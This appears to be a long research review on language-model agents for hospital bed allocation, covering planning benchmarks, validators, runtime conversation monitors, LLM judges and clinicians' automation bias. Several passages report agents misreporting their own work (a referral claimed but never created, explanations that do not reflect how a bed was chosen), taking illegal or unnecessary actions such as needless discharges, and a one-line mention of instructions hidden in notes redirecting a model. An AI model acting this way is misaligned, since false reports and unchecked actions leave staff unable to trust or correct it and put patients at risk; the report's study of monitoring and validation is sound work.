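| Infeasible cases recognised offline | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Infeasible cases recognised online | 20.8% | 8.3% |

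The hospital domain was the hardest offline and the second hardest online, after stacking blocks. The best scores were 50% offline and 25% online, or four and two of the eight solvable hospital tasks. Two of the eight were not solved offline by any model with any prompt, though their shortest plans take only six and nine actions.

Most of the failures were illegal steps. The published percentages correspond to 192 offline attempts at solvable hospital tasks. Only 54 of these produced a plan that followed the rules throughout, and 53 of those plans also put the patients in the right beds. Online, 75 of the 96 attempts ended with an illegal action.

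Changing the prompt raised some models' scores. Across the five domains, telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its offline score from 57.5% to 77.5%, but no style of prompt improved on a plain request for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The most elaborate method, in which the model proposes several continuations and scores them, used about 22 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) as a plain request and lowered the score for three of the four models. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to reach 25 percentage points to be significant, so some of the gains may well be real. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the design of the agent.

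### When no permitted bed exists

The researchers made the infeasible tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for instance by removing the only lorry in a parcel's destination city. They also told the models how to declare that a task had no solution. Across all five domains, the models correctly declared this in only 32 of 360 attempts at infeasible tasks. On the hospital tasks, they recognised 7 of 48 infeasible cases offline and 5 of 24 online. Both rates are better than the overall average, but only two hospital tasks were infeasible, so the difference may reflect those two tasks more than hospital tasks in general.

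In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models only once claimed that no solution existed. When they declared a task impossible, they were right 32 times out of 33, but when they offered a plan, it was almost no evidence that a solution existed.

When a hospital is nearly full, more patients will have no permitted bed, and staff will be more rushed. If the agent suggests a bed for one of these patients anyway, the suggestion breaks a rule, and the bed manager has to notice. Until then, nobody starts trying to free a suitable bed.

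An agent that acts by itself can do damage before it takes an illegal action. About nine in ten of the infeasible cases that the models missed online ended with an illegal action, and the agent may have taken several legal actions first. In a real hospital, each of those legal actions could be a patient moved to another bed unnecessarily.

### Why a second model did not help

In one of the three agent designs, a critic approved or rejected each action before the agent took it. The critic was a separate call to the same model, which received the history of the attempt and the proposed action.

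Adding a critic did not improve the success rate of any of the four models. GPT-4o-mini solved 7.5% of the solvable tasks without a critic and none with one. Illegal actions ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks with a critic and 67% without. With a critic, the agents recognised none of the infeasible cases. Each rejection used up one of the permitted calls, so 15% of the attempts at solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without a critic.

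The critic read the same history as the agent and could not check the beds themselves. Because it was the same model, it was also prone to the same mistakes. After Bruno's transfer, that history contains a confirmation and no mention of a dirty bed. A model that fails to account for the cleaning when it chooses the next action will probably fail to do so again when it reviews that action. VAL avoids this problem by computing the state of every bed after each step.

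A critic that could query the beds, or one built on a different model, might do better, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested neither. They cite earlier work by Stechly and others in which a model's criticism of its own plans made the plans worse, while a sound external verifier improved them.

### What newer models change

These results come from models that are now old. The two OpenAI models came out in 2024, and none of the four models tested reasons at length before answering. The researchers chose such models because the prompts and agent designs under test were invented for them, and they warn that reasoning models may behave differently. They also ran each combination only once per task.

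Reasoning models do plan much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition and checked every answer with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205. The best conventional planning program, given half an hour per task, solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it was not relying much on familiar words.

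None of these tasks concerns beds, but they are probably much harder than those in the simulated hospital. GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o that also answers without long reasoning, solved only 20 of the 360. A model that solves two-thirds of them would therefore probably solve most of the hospital tasks too. But Corrêa and colleagues gave the models the PDDL itself, whereas a bed manager would type a request in ordinary language. They also report no infeasible tasks, and the models did not act step by step.

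The best evidence on infeasible cases comes from *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), a set of 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla. Of these, 256 have no solution, often by a narrow margin, as when a problem requires 187 units and only 186 are available. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 99.6% of the infeasible problems and correctly answered 99 of the 100 allocation problems. Bed allocation is one of the ten types of allocation problem, but Masud and colleagues give no separate score for it.

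Reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement. The smaller model Qwen3.5-27B recognised 64.1% of the infeasible problems when it answered directly and 90.2% when it reasoned first. These figures understate the improvement, because the model also declared 41% of the solvable problems impossible without reasoning, but only 2% with it. *TRIAGE* (2026) found a smaller gain when it tested whether models leave unanswerable questions out of their plans for a set of exam-style questions. Extended reasoning raised the average detection rate across ten models from 26% to 47%.

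Even GPT-6.1 Sol got 13 of the 1,000 problems wrong, and some of its mistakes would matter on a ward. In one problem, it scheduled an ultrasound scan 40 minutes after a blood test, although the required wait was 45 minutes. It failed to recognise only one infeasible problem. The plan it proposed for that problem cost 61,800 taka, one taka over budget, but it gave the total as 60,300, so anyone who relied on that total would have thought the plan was within budget.

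These studies suggest that a current reasoning model would get most short bed plans right and recognise most infeasible cases, provided that it had all the rules and the correct facts. Failure rates measured on GPT-4o should not be used as estimates for such a model. But Masud and colleagues tested only single answers to self-contained problems, and none of these studies ran a newer model on the hospital tasks or let one act step by step on a bed record that other people were changing. A hospital would need that evidence before letting an agent write to the record.

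### Deciding who can leave intensive care

In the simulated hospital, the agent can discharge any patient who is in a bed, whether or not the patient is well enough to leave. If the goal had mentioned only Ana, the agent could have discharged Bruno, cleaned the isolation bed and admitted Ana. This plan follows every rule and has three steps, the same number as the plan that moves Bruno, so the benchmark would give both plans full marks.

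Doctors have to judge whether a patient can leave intensive care, and each discharge frees one of the hospital's scarcer beds. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the physicians of an intensive care unit in Istanbul. The prospective study covered 398 patients between September 2024 and May 2025. The physicians, who did not see the models' answers, discharged 241 patients and kept 157.

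ChatGPT agreed with the physicians on 87.2% of the patients and Gemini on 66.3%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.737 for ChatGPT and 0.379 for Gemini. The errors had different consequences for beds:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Advised discharge, but the physicians kept the patient | 17 | 6 |
| Advised keeping the patient, but the physicians discharged them | 34 | 128 |

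If staff had followed Gemini, more than half of the patients whom the physicians discharged would have stayed in intensive care. None of the discharged patients returned to the unit within 24 hours, so most of those beds would probably have been occupied unnecessarily. ChatGPT would have freed many more beds but would have discharged 17 patients against the physicians' judgement. It wrongly recommended discharging some patients with recent seizures and some on high-flow oxygen.

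Turan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini may come from how they set up the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better one. They used a customised version of ChatGPT, with built-in instructions based on discharge guidelines and a fixed answer format, but used Gemini in its standard form and typed in the prompt with each case.

Many of the cases were also easy. For patients who died in the unit, the researchers used data from the day before death. Of the 157 patients whom the physicians kept, 96 were on a ventilator, compared with none of the 241 whom they discharged. A rule that discharged everyone who was not on a ventilator would therefore have agreed with the physicians on 337 of the 398 patients, or 84.7%, close to ChatGPT's 87.2%. The rule would have discharged 61 patients too early, compared with 17 for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT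 did add something, but much less than its score suggests.

Turan and colleagues looked separately at borderline patients, who were breathing without a ventilator and needed no drugs to support their circulation but were not obviously well. Kappa for this group fell to 0.343 for ChatGPT and 0.067 for Gemini. ChatGPT advised discharge for about 43% of the borderline patients whom the physicians kept. These are the patients a doctor might want a second opinion about. Newer models might do better, but this would be harder to establish than for bed plans, because there is no formal rule to check answers against and physicians disagree about who is ready to leave.

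### Adding a validator

Placement rules are easier to check, and a validator can check each action before it takes effect. The language model would interpret the request and propose a placement, and the validator would block any placement that broke a rule. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend this arrangement, and their results support it, since illegal actions accounted for 84% of the failed online attempts at solvable tasks. The check needs no second language model and works the same way whichever model the hospital uses.

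Formal tools seem to help weaker models most. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) combined language models with PDDL planning and tested them on an established set of planning tasks. The average success rate of GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini-3-flash gained almost nothing, because it already solved about 97% of the tasks by itself. Even a model that good may still need the validator in a hospital. If a bed assistant were right 97% of the time, a hospital that made 100 placements a day would have about three wrong ones, and staff would not know which placements were wrong.

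Blocking a bad placement doesn't ensure that the agent will find a good one. In the online tests, a validator that checked actions before they took effect would have turned every illegal action into an error. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues say it is an open question whether the agents would have recovered from these errors. An agent told that the isolation bed is dirty might clean it, or it might keep trying other forbidden beds until someone stopped it.

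Infeasible cases are a bigger problem, because rejecting one proposal doesn't prove that no valid one exists. Suppose the only two beds are an isolation bed, occupied by Bruno, and a standard bed, occupied by Clara. Ana needs isolation, and all three patients must have a bed, which is impossible. Under the simulated hospital's rules, an agent could still discharge Clara, clean her bed, transfer Bruno to it, clean the isolation bed and admit Ana. Each step is legal, so a validator that checked the steps individually would pass them all. Only a check of the final goal would reveal that Clara no longer has a bed, and by then she would have left the hospital.

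To establish that no solution exists, the hospital needs a program that searches every possibility, such as a planner or an optimiser with enough time to finish. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which a planner works out which goals conflict and a language model explains the conflict to the user. The useful answer for the bed manager would be that Ana, Bruno and Clara cannot all have beds. A person would then decide what to give up.

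Missing rules also remain a problem. In the simulated hospital, an agent may unblock any blocked bed, so a validator would let it put an isolation room with a broken door back into use. The validator also checks the plan against a formal goal, which a person or program has to derive from the bed manager's request. If the manager asks for an isolation bed for Ana and the formal goal doesn't mention Bruno, the validator will accept a plan that sends him home.

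## How can the conversation itself go wrong?

A validator can only check the placement it receives. A placement can pass every rule and still be wrong if the bed manager meant a different patient, or if the emergency nurse mentioned an infection and the message never reached the validator. In a conversational system, these details come from what people type and say and from how the software interprets it. The trials of bed agents were too small to yield error rates, so the figures must come from other clinical tasks, mostly writing notes and summaries.

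### The wrong patient or the wrong bed

The bed manager might type "Put Ana in 312 once her flu test comes back negative". A chatbot like the one in Porto Alegre extracts only an intent and its details, here a patient and a bed, so it could drop the condition about the flu test and place Ana at once. The validator would not block the placement, because nobody has yet recorded that Ana needs isolation. A language model would be more likely to interpret the condition correctly, but it would also have to store it until the result arrived.

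Staff can speak to MAIDS as well as type, and speech recognition adds another source of error. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, transcribed phone calls in which doctors arranged to send patients with suspected heart attacks to a hospital in Nashville. In the six calls they checked word by word, the speech recogniser got about one word in 70 wrong (70 of 4,865). That rate is low, but the count excluded slightly misspelt surnames, which matter more when the task is to find the right patient. Labels such as "301b" and "301d" are also easy to confuse over the phone because they sound alike.

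People often refer to a bed without naming it. In the conversation about Patient8, the operator proposes the bed that Patient6 left the day before. Engelmann and colleagues translate this into a formula that describes any bed Patient6 had that day. If Patient6 had changed beds during the day, two beds would fit, and the database agent might return either. The safe response would be to ask the operator which bed they meant. Bed numbers are also easy to confuse, even in writing. The published account of this conversation has the operator asking about 202a in the middle of a discussion of 202b, apparently by mistake.

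Language-model agents can ask what a user means, but they don't do so reliably. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tested them on ambiguous questions about hospital records, with another language model playing the user. The agents often succeeded in at least one of five attempts at a task but were much less likely to succeed in all five. A bed manager therefore can't assume that an agent will understand a phrase because it has understood it before.

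### Facts that are out of date, missing or invented

At 14:00 the chatbot reports that bed 312 is free and asks whether to book it. The bed manager takes a phone call and answers "yes" at 14:10, but by then a colleague has given the bed to another patient. The system will catch this if it looks up the bed again before writing to the record, but not if it relies on the conversation.

In MAIDS, the shared record of claims, $CS$, can go out of date too. When somebody asserts a claim $p$, the record changes as follows:

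$$CS \leftarrow CS \cup \{p\}$$

The new record is the old one plus $p$. Questions and challenges leave it unchanged, and no move in the dialogue withdraws a claim. The claim that bed 312 is free would therefore stay in the record after the bed was filled, unless the programmers added a way to remove it. Language-model agents have a similar problem, because their own earlier messages remain part of the text they work from.

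A fact can also be lost before it reaches the validator. Suppose the emergency nurse writes "Woman, 71, pneumonia, flu swab sent, needs a medical bed", and the agent tells the bed manager that a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia needs a medical bed. The agent's message is true but omits the swab. PDDL treats any fact missing from the problem file as false, so if the swab isn't in the file, the validator will treat the woman as someone who doesn't need isolation and will pass a shared room.

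Sometimes the agent has the right records but looks in the wrong field. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a test of agents that answer questions about hospital records, includes a case in which the agent retrieved all 77 of a patient's medication requests and wrongly concluded that none was for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid. One request was for famotidine, but the drug's name was in a separate, linked entry, and the agent checked only for names written in the requests themselves. An agent could miss a need for isolation in the same way if some wards tick a box for it and others write it in a note.

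Invented facts can be hard to spot because they are usually plausible. In Brazil, both men and women are called Darci. If a request for a patient called Darci doesn't mention sex, an agent might fill in "female" and propose a women's room. Other errors replace one term with a similar one. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate". *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on the removal of clots from brain arteries and found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned whether the artery was on the left or right side of the body. An agent that allocates beds could similarly confuse 202a with 202b.

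Language models can also record a possibility as a fact. Wrenn and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise 31 of the transfer calls. Several times it listed a drug as given when the doctor had only said they were considering it or had it ready. Seven of the summaries included times that nobody had stated. A bed agent that made the same mistake could treat "we might move Bruno this afternoon" as a definite plan and offer his bed to someone else.

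An agent may be wrong about what it has done. In one run from *PhysicianBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 included an urgent referral to a heart specialist in its written plan but never created the referral. A bed agent might likewise tell the bed manager that it has called the cleaners when it hasn't. The room would stay dirty while the patient waited, and the bed manager would have no reason to follow up with the cleaners.

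### How often it happens

Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by language models. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. At that hallucination rate, a ten-sentence message would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one invented statement, if errors occurred independently.

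In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted whole notes instead of sentences. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products that listen to a consultation and write the note. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that remained after a strict review by two language models. The products had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes made up names and dates that a record would have supplied. These errors would be less likely in a hospital system, and without them the rate was 24.8%.

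These rates depend heavily on who counts the errors and how. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error. If one vendor claims a 5% error rate and another claims 20%, a hospital can't tell which product is better without knowing how each vendor counted.

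It is also unclear whether omissions or inventions are more common. The doctors in the chart-review study reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, and the raters of the transfer calls also noted many omissions. Earlier audits of note-writing products put omissions at 54% to 86% of all errors, whereas Fox and colleagues put them at 23.1%. They argue that differences in counting could explain a gap this large.

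Most errors in a clinical summary probably do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits had a low potential for harm on average. But a bed request contains only a few facts, and most of them help determine the bed. A wrong age that might not matter in a long summary could put a child on an adult ward if it appeared in a bed request.

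### Exceptions, reasons and private details

When a nurse says, "She can share with the teenager in 202 tonight", the exception covers one patient, one room and one night. If the agent records only that the age rule doesn't apply to this woman, it could later put her in a room with any adolescent in the hospital. The exception for Patient8 was too broad in the same way. An agent might also treat a tentative remark as permission, or miss that the nurse has changed her mind. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, two of the three products recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken that statement back.

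The reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that produced its advice. Suppose a language model suggests room 201 for Ana and, when the bed manager asks why, replies that the room is close to the nurses' station. The model may have picked 201 because it came first in the list. It writes the explanation as new text, and nothing guarantees that this matches how it chose the room. Relying on this explanation, the bed manager might then turn down a better room because it is further from the nurses' station.

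Reading an agent's reasoning can also make its errors harder to detect. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used six language models to judge how well other agents had carried out tasks in a hospital record. Some of the runs contained a value that contradicted the record. The judges' detection rate for these false values was 18 percentage points lower when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and the record's replies. Hospital staff may respond differently.

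A correct reply can also reach the wrong person. In MAIDS, the assistant addresses some messages to everyone in the conversation, including that Patient8 needs intensive care and that Patient5 is an adolescent. An operator and a nurse arranging beds probably need to know this, but a porter in the same chat wouldn't need to know that a bed is unsuitable because the man next to it has tuberculosis. Engelmann and colleagues assume that everyone in the main conversation also takes part in its side conversations, and they leave restrictions on side conversations for future work.

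Instructions hidden in notes or messages can also redirect a language model that reads them.

### A monitor for the bed conversation

Some of these failures disturb the order of a conversation. Someone asks a question and gets no answer, or changes the subject while a decision is still open. Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, built a runtime monitor to detect this in the Porto Alegre bed system. When an operator asks the assistant to validate a placement, the message takes the following path:

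1. A program called the Sniffer, which observes all messages between the agents, picks up a copy.
2. A connecting program puts the copy into a standard format, with the sender, the receiver, the type of message and its content, and sends it to the monitor.
3. The monitor compares the message with what its rules allow at that point and returns a verdict.
4. If the message breaks a rule, the connecting program adds this fact to the beliefs of a warning agent.
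5. The warning agent tells the agents involved, which can then try to recover.

The monitor is separate from the agents, so programmers can add or change a rule about the conversation without rewriting each agent. They write the rules in RML (Runtime Monitoring Language), a language for describing which sequences of messages a system may produce. Any message that the rules don't allow after the ones before it is a violation.

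The monitor checks messages between agents and never receives the user's original words. The "operator" in these messages is the communication agent that represents the user. If Dialogflow misreads a request, the monitor receives the misread version and accepts it if it comes at a permitted point in the conversation. The monitor also receives the content of every message, including patients' details, so the hospital has to protect the monitor as carefully as the bed system.

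### No new topic before a decision

Engelmann and colleagues print two rules for the bed system. The topic rule requires the operator to settle the result of a validation before raising anything else. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
conversation = validation*
validation   = ASK_TO_VALIDATE  reply
reply        = (RESULT  decision)  or  OTHER_ANSWER
decision     = CHOICE  reply
```

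The words in capitals are messages, and the asterisk means "any number of times". After the operator asks for a validation, the assistant must reply. If the assistant has a result, the operator must choose one of four options: place all the patients in the plan, place only those whose placements are valid, place nobody, or ask for an optimised allocation. The assistant then replies to that choice. If the assistant has no result to report, the operator can move on.

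Suppose the operator wants to put Ana in bed 312 and then thinks of Bruno:

| Message | What may come next |
|---|---|
| The operator asks the assistant to validate Ana's placement in 312 | A reply from the assistant |
| The assistant reports that 312 is on the wrong speciality's ward and asks what to do | One of the operator's four choices |
| The operator asks whether bed 314 suits Bruno | Nothing, because this question breaks the rule |

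The assistant also exchanges messages with the validator and the optimiser before it reports the result. Neither the published rule nor the table includes these messages.

Without the rule, the assistant might reply that 314 suits Bruno and ask whether to book it. If the operator said "yes", the assistant might apply that answer to both open questions and put Ana in 312 as well.

As printed, the definition of OTHER_ANSWER matches any answer from the assistant, including a result, so the monitor has to try the RESULT option first. If it accepted either reading, the operator could ask for a second validation while the first was still open, which the rule is meant to prevent.

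In a run in January 2023, the chatbot suggested a bed for one patient and asked whether to confirm it. The user instead asked about a different patient and bed. The warning agent reported a violation, and the chatbot apologised and said it first needed an answer to its earlier question. The log shows that the ontology agent had already started to check the new bed when the warning came. That did no harm, because checking a bed changes nothing. If the user had instead ordered the chatbot to place a patient, an equally late warning might have come after the placement.

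RV4JaCa only detects the violation and passes on the warning. Each developer has to decide how the agents should recover, and the right response depends on why the user changed the subject. Suppose a patient on a ward has just collapsed and the bed manager asks for an intensive care bed immediately. The rule has no exception for emergencies, so it counts this request as a violation too. If the chatbot refuses to help until the bed manager answers the question about Ana, it wastes time and gives the bed manager a reason to type "yes" just to get past the question. It would be safer to set Ana's placement aside without booking it, deal with the urgent request, and return to Ana afterwards.

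The four choices also don't include asking why the placement failed, which a careful bed manager might well want to know. Under the published rule, asking for the reason before making a decision would be a violation. But if the assistant reports that a placement breaks the isolation rule and the operator tells it to place everyone anyway, the monitor does not flag a violation, because that is one of the four choices. The monitor checks the order of the conversation and has no information about whether a placement is safe.

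### An answer before the next question

The reply rule applies to any two participants, A and B:

```
( question(A → B)  answer(B → A) )*
```

If A asks B a question, the next message must be B's answer to A. A and B are placeholders that the monitor fills in when it detects the question, so programmers don't have to change the rule when they add an agent.

Read literally, this rule would flag the assistant for consulting another agent before answering the operator. If the operator asks whether there is a free isolation room, the assistant may need to ask the database agent. The rule requires the next message to be the assistant's answer to the operator, so the monitor would treat this question as a violation. This is an inference from the published definition. Engelmann and colleagues say they tested the rule but don't report false alarms of this kind. In the January 2023 log, the assistant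 consults the optimiser without triggering a warning, so the monitor in that run probably either didn't use the reply rule or didn't apply it to such messages.

A small change would allow the assistant to look things up:

```
exchange(A, B) = question(A → B)  exchange(B, anyone)*  answer(B → A)
```

Now B may ask other agents any number of questions before answering A, as long as each question also gets an answer. The rule would still fail if two bed managers used the system at once, because one manager's question could arrive before the other's answer. RML has an operator for overlapping sequences, so programmers could allow for this as well.

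The reply rule is also too permissive because it specifies who must send the answer and to whom, but not what the answer must contain. If the operator asks whether bed 312 is free, the assistant can satisfy the rule by replying that bed 314 is clean.

The monitor can also miss a failure to reply, because it produces a verdict only when a new message arrives. If the assistant never answers and nobody writes anything else, the monitor reports nothing. In the São Lucas trial with fictitious patients, the optimiser agent reported an error and the user received no reply. To catch such a failure promptly, the monitor would need a timer as well as a rule about message order.

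### Later monitors

In *RV4Chatbot* (2024), Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, two of whom had already worked on RV4JaCa, describe a monitor they developed for the conversation between the user and the chatbot. The chatbot sends the monitor each request it recognises, and then each action it intends to take. If either breaks a rule, the chatbot doesn't carry out the action and explains the problem to the user.

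They built versions for two chatbot platforms, and only one fully follows this design. The Dialogflow version checks an action before carrying it out, but the Rasa version can stop the chatbot only after the wrong action has taken place. The researchers accepted this because it made the monitor much easier to add. In a hospital, staff might already be acting on the wrong placement by the time the chatbot stops.

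In the test, a user told the chatbot to add and remove objects on a simulated factory floor, but the three rules it had to follow have counterparts in a hospital. One forbids placing an object where another already stands, just as a bed can't take two patients. Another forbids describing a position relative to an object that isn't there, which is like asking for the bed next to Bruno's after he has gone home. The third requires the chatbot to be more than 60% confident that it has understood each message. Gatti and colleagues report that the monitor enforced all three rules correctly and added almost no delay in a test conversation of 12 messages.

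The factory monitor used earlier messages in the conversation to work out which positions were occupied. This is reasonable if every change goes through the chatbot. In a hospital, nurses also arrange patient moves by telephone, so a monitor would have to check the bed record, and even that may be out of date.

RV4Chatbot depends on the chatbot sorting each message into a known intent. Chatbots based on language models may not do this, and Gatti and colleagues left them to future work. Ghafouri tested one alternative, having other language models review what an agent has done. She inserted a single error into each of 416 copies of correct runs. In some, the agent acted on the wrong patient's record, skipped a required laboratory check, or claimed to have placed an order that it hadn't.

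When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no better than chance at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Many of the errors, including half of those involving the wrong patient, left the final answer unchanged and so couldn't be detected from it. When the judges also saw the agent's actions and what the record returned, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs and caught most of the errors. A bed manager who reads only the chatbot's last message is in much the same position as the judges who saw only the final answer.

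Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record detected 97% of the inserted errors. But Ghafouri chose the types of error herself, and natural errors may be harder to detect. She also counted a run as correct only if a rule-based checker had already passed it, so the study provides little evidence of how often such a checker would raise false alarms in normal use. Finally, the judges reviewed finished runs, whereas a hospital would want the check done before the agent changed the record.

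A language-model agent's conversation has no fixed format, but the commands it sends to the bed record do, so a monitor could enforce rules about their order. One rule might require the agent to look up a bed immediately before assigning it, which would catch many cases of outdated bed status. Another might stop the agent from telling the bed manager that the cleaners are on their way unless it has sent them a request. Neither rule would help if the agent had confused two patients named Maria da Silva from the start.

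## Do staff notice wrong advice?

If an agent confuses two patients and neither a validator nor a monitor detects the mistake, the bed manager can still refuse the suggestion. Leaving the final decision to a person makes the agent safe only if that person notices most of the mistakes, and experiments with other clinical staff suggest that they miss many.

None of the experiments below involved bed managers. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared nurses' forecasts with a machine-learning model's at six hospitals. This is fairly close to bed work, but the study did not test how nurses respond to a wrong forecast. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from diagnosis and patient monitoring. Bed managers can check a placement against written rules, so they might catch broken rules more often than doctors catch wrong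 diagnoses, but they have no such advantage when a fact is missing from the request.

### Accepting bad advice and refusing good advice

Over-reliance means accepting advice that the person could have recognised as wrong. Suppose the agent suggests a shared room for the woman with suspected influenza, and the request on the bed manager's screen mentions her flu swab. A manager who accepts the room has over-relied on the agent. If the emergency department never mentioned the swab, the manager could not have known the advice was wrong, and telling managers to be more careful would not prevent the same mistake. Under-reliance means refusing advice that is right. The patient may then stay in the emergency department while the manager looks for a bed that the agent had already found.

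Staff can also take the lack of a warning from an agent to mean that nothing is wrong. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has not flagged anything. It also describes a nurse who has seen so many false sepsis alerts that she dismisses the next one by reflex. In bed allocation, a manager might not ask about isolation if a chatbot reports no broken rules.

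The share of advice that staff follow doesn't show how often they accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a manager who accepts 95% of its suggestions may have rejected the 5% that were wrong or a random 5%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of agreement rates. A better method is to ask staff for their own decision, show them the advice, and then let them decide again.

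Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method with 46 dermatology physicians and a language-model assistant that cites medical sources. They calculated two rates:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by correct advice}}$$

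$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{correct first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

The physicians took the assistant's correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When the assistant was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17. The assistant made these errors without the researchers planting them. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both measures. The assistant still helped the physicians overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

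The rate at which people resist wrong advice needs to be read together with the rate at which they accept correct advice, because a person can resist wrong advice by ignoring all advice. In the dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants kept a correct answer about 85% of the time when the advice was wrong, but adopted correct advice only about 10% of the time when their own answer was wrong. Misleading advice still reduced their accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. In another task, about art, the non-experts who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

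### What happened when the advice was wrong

In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

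The group with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice, so the loss on the faulty cases was probably about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have done alone.

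One experiment compared nurses' performance with and without help from software, though the software was an early-warning algorithm rather than a language model. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. Better performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others. Their article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without help when the algorithm's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Presumably, a fall of 100% means that the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that participants worried more about the patients who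 were safe. Misleading predictions worsened performance even in routine cases that nurses handled easily by themselves.

Almost all of those participants were students. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises a study of qualified staff by Kücking and others, in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect ones significantly reduced accuracy. Staff with longer work experience were less susceptible to incorrect recommendations.

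Staff failing to notice wrong advice is a problem older than language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. After that, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital should tolerate from a bed agent.

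Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), written by the developers of a pathology tool, reports a randomised trial in which the tool's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That definition presumably excludes cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake unaided, so pathologists may have accepted a wrong answer in more than 12 observations. Even so, most of the tool's errors did not turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong suggestions lowered overall accuracy among physicians and students examining pictures of eardrums, but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

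*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. However, doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the comparison does not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

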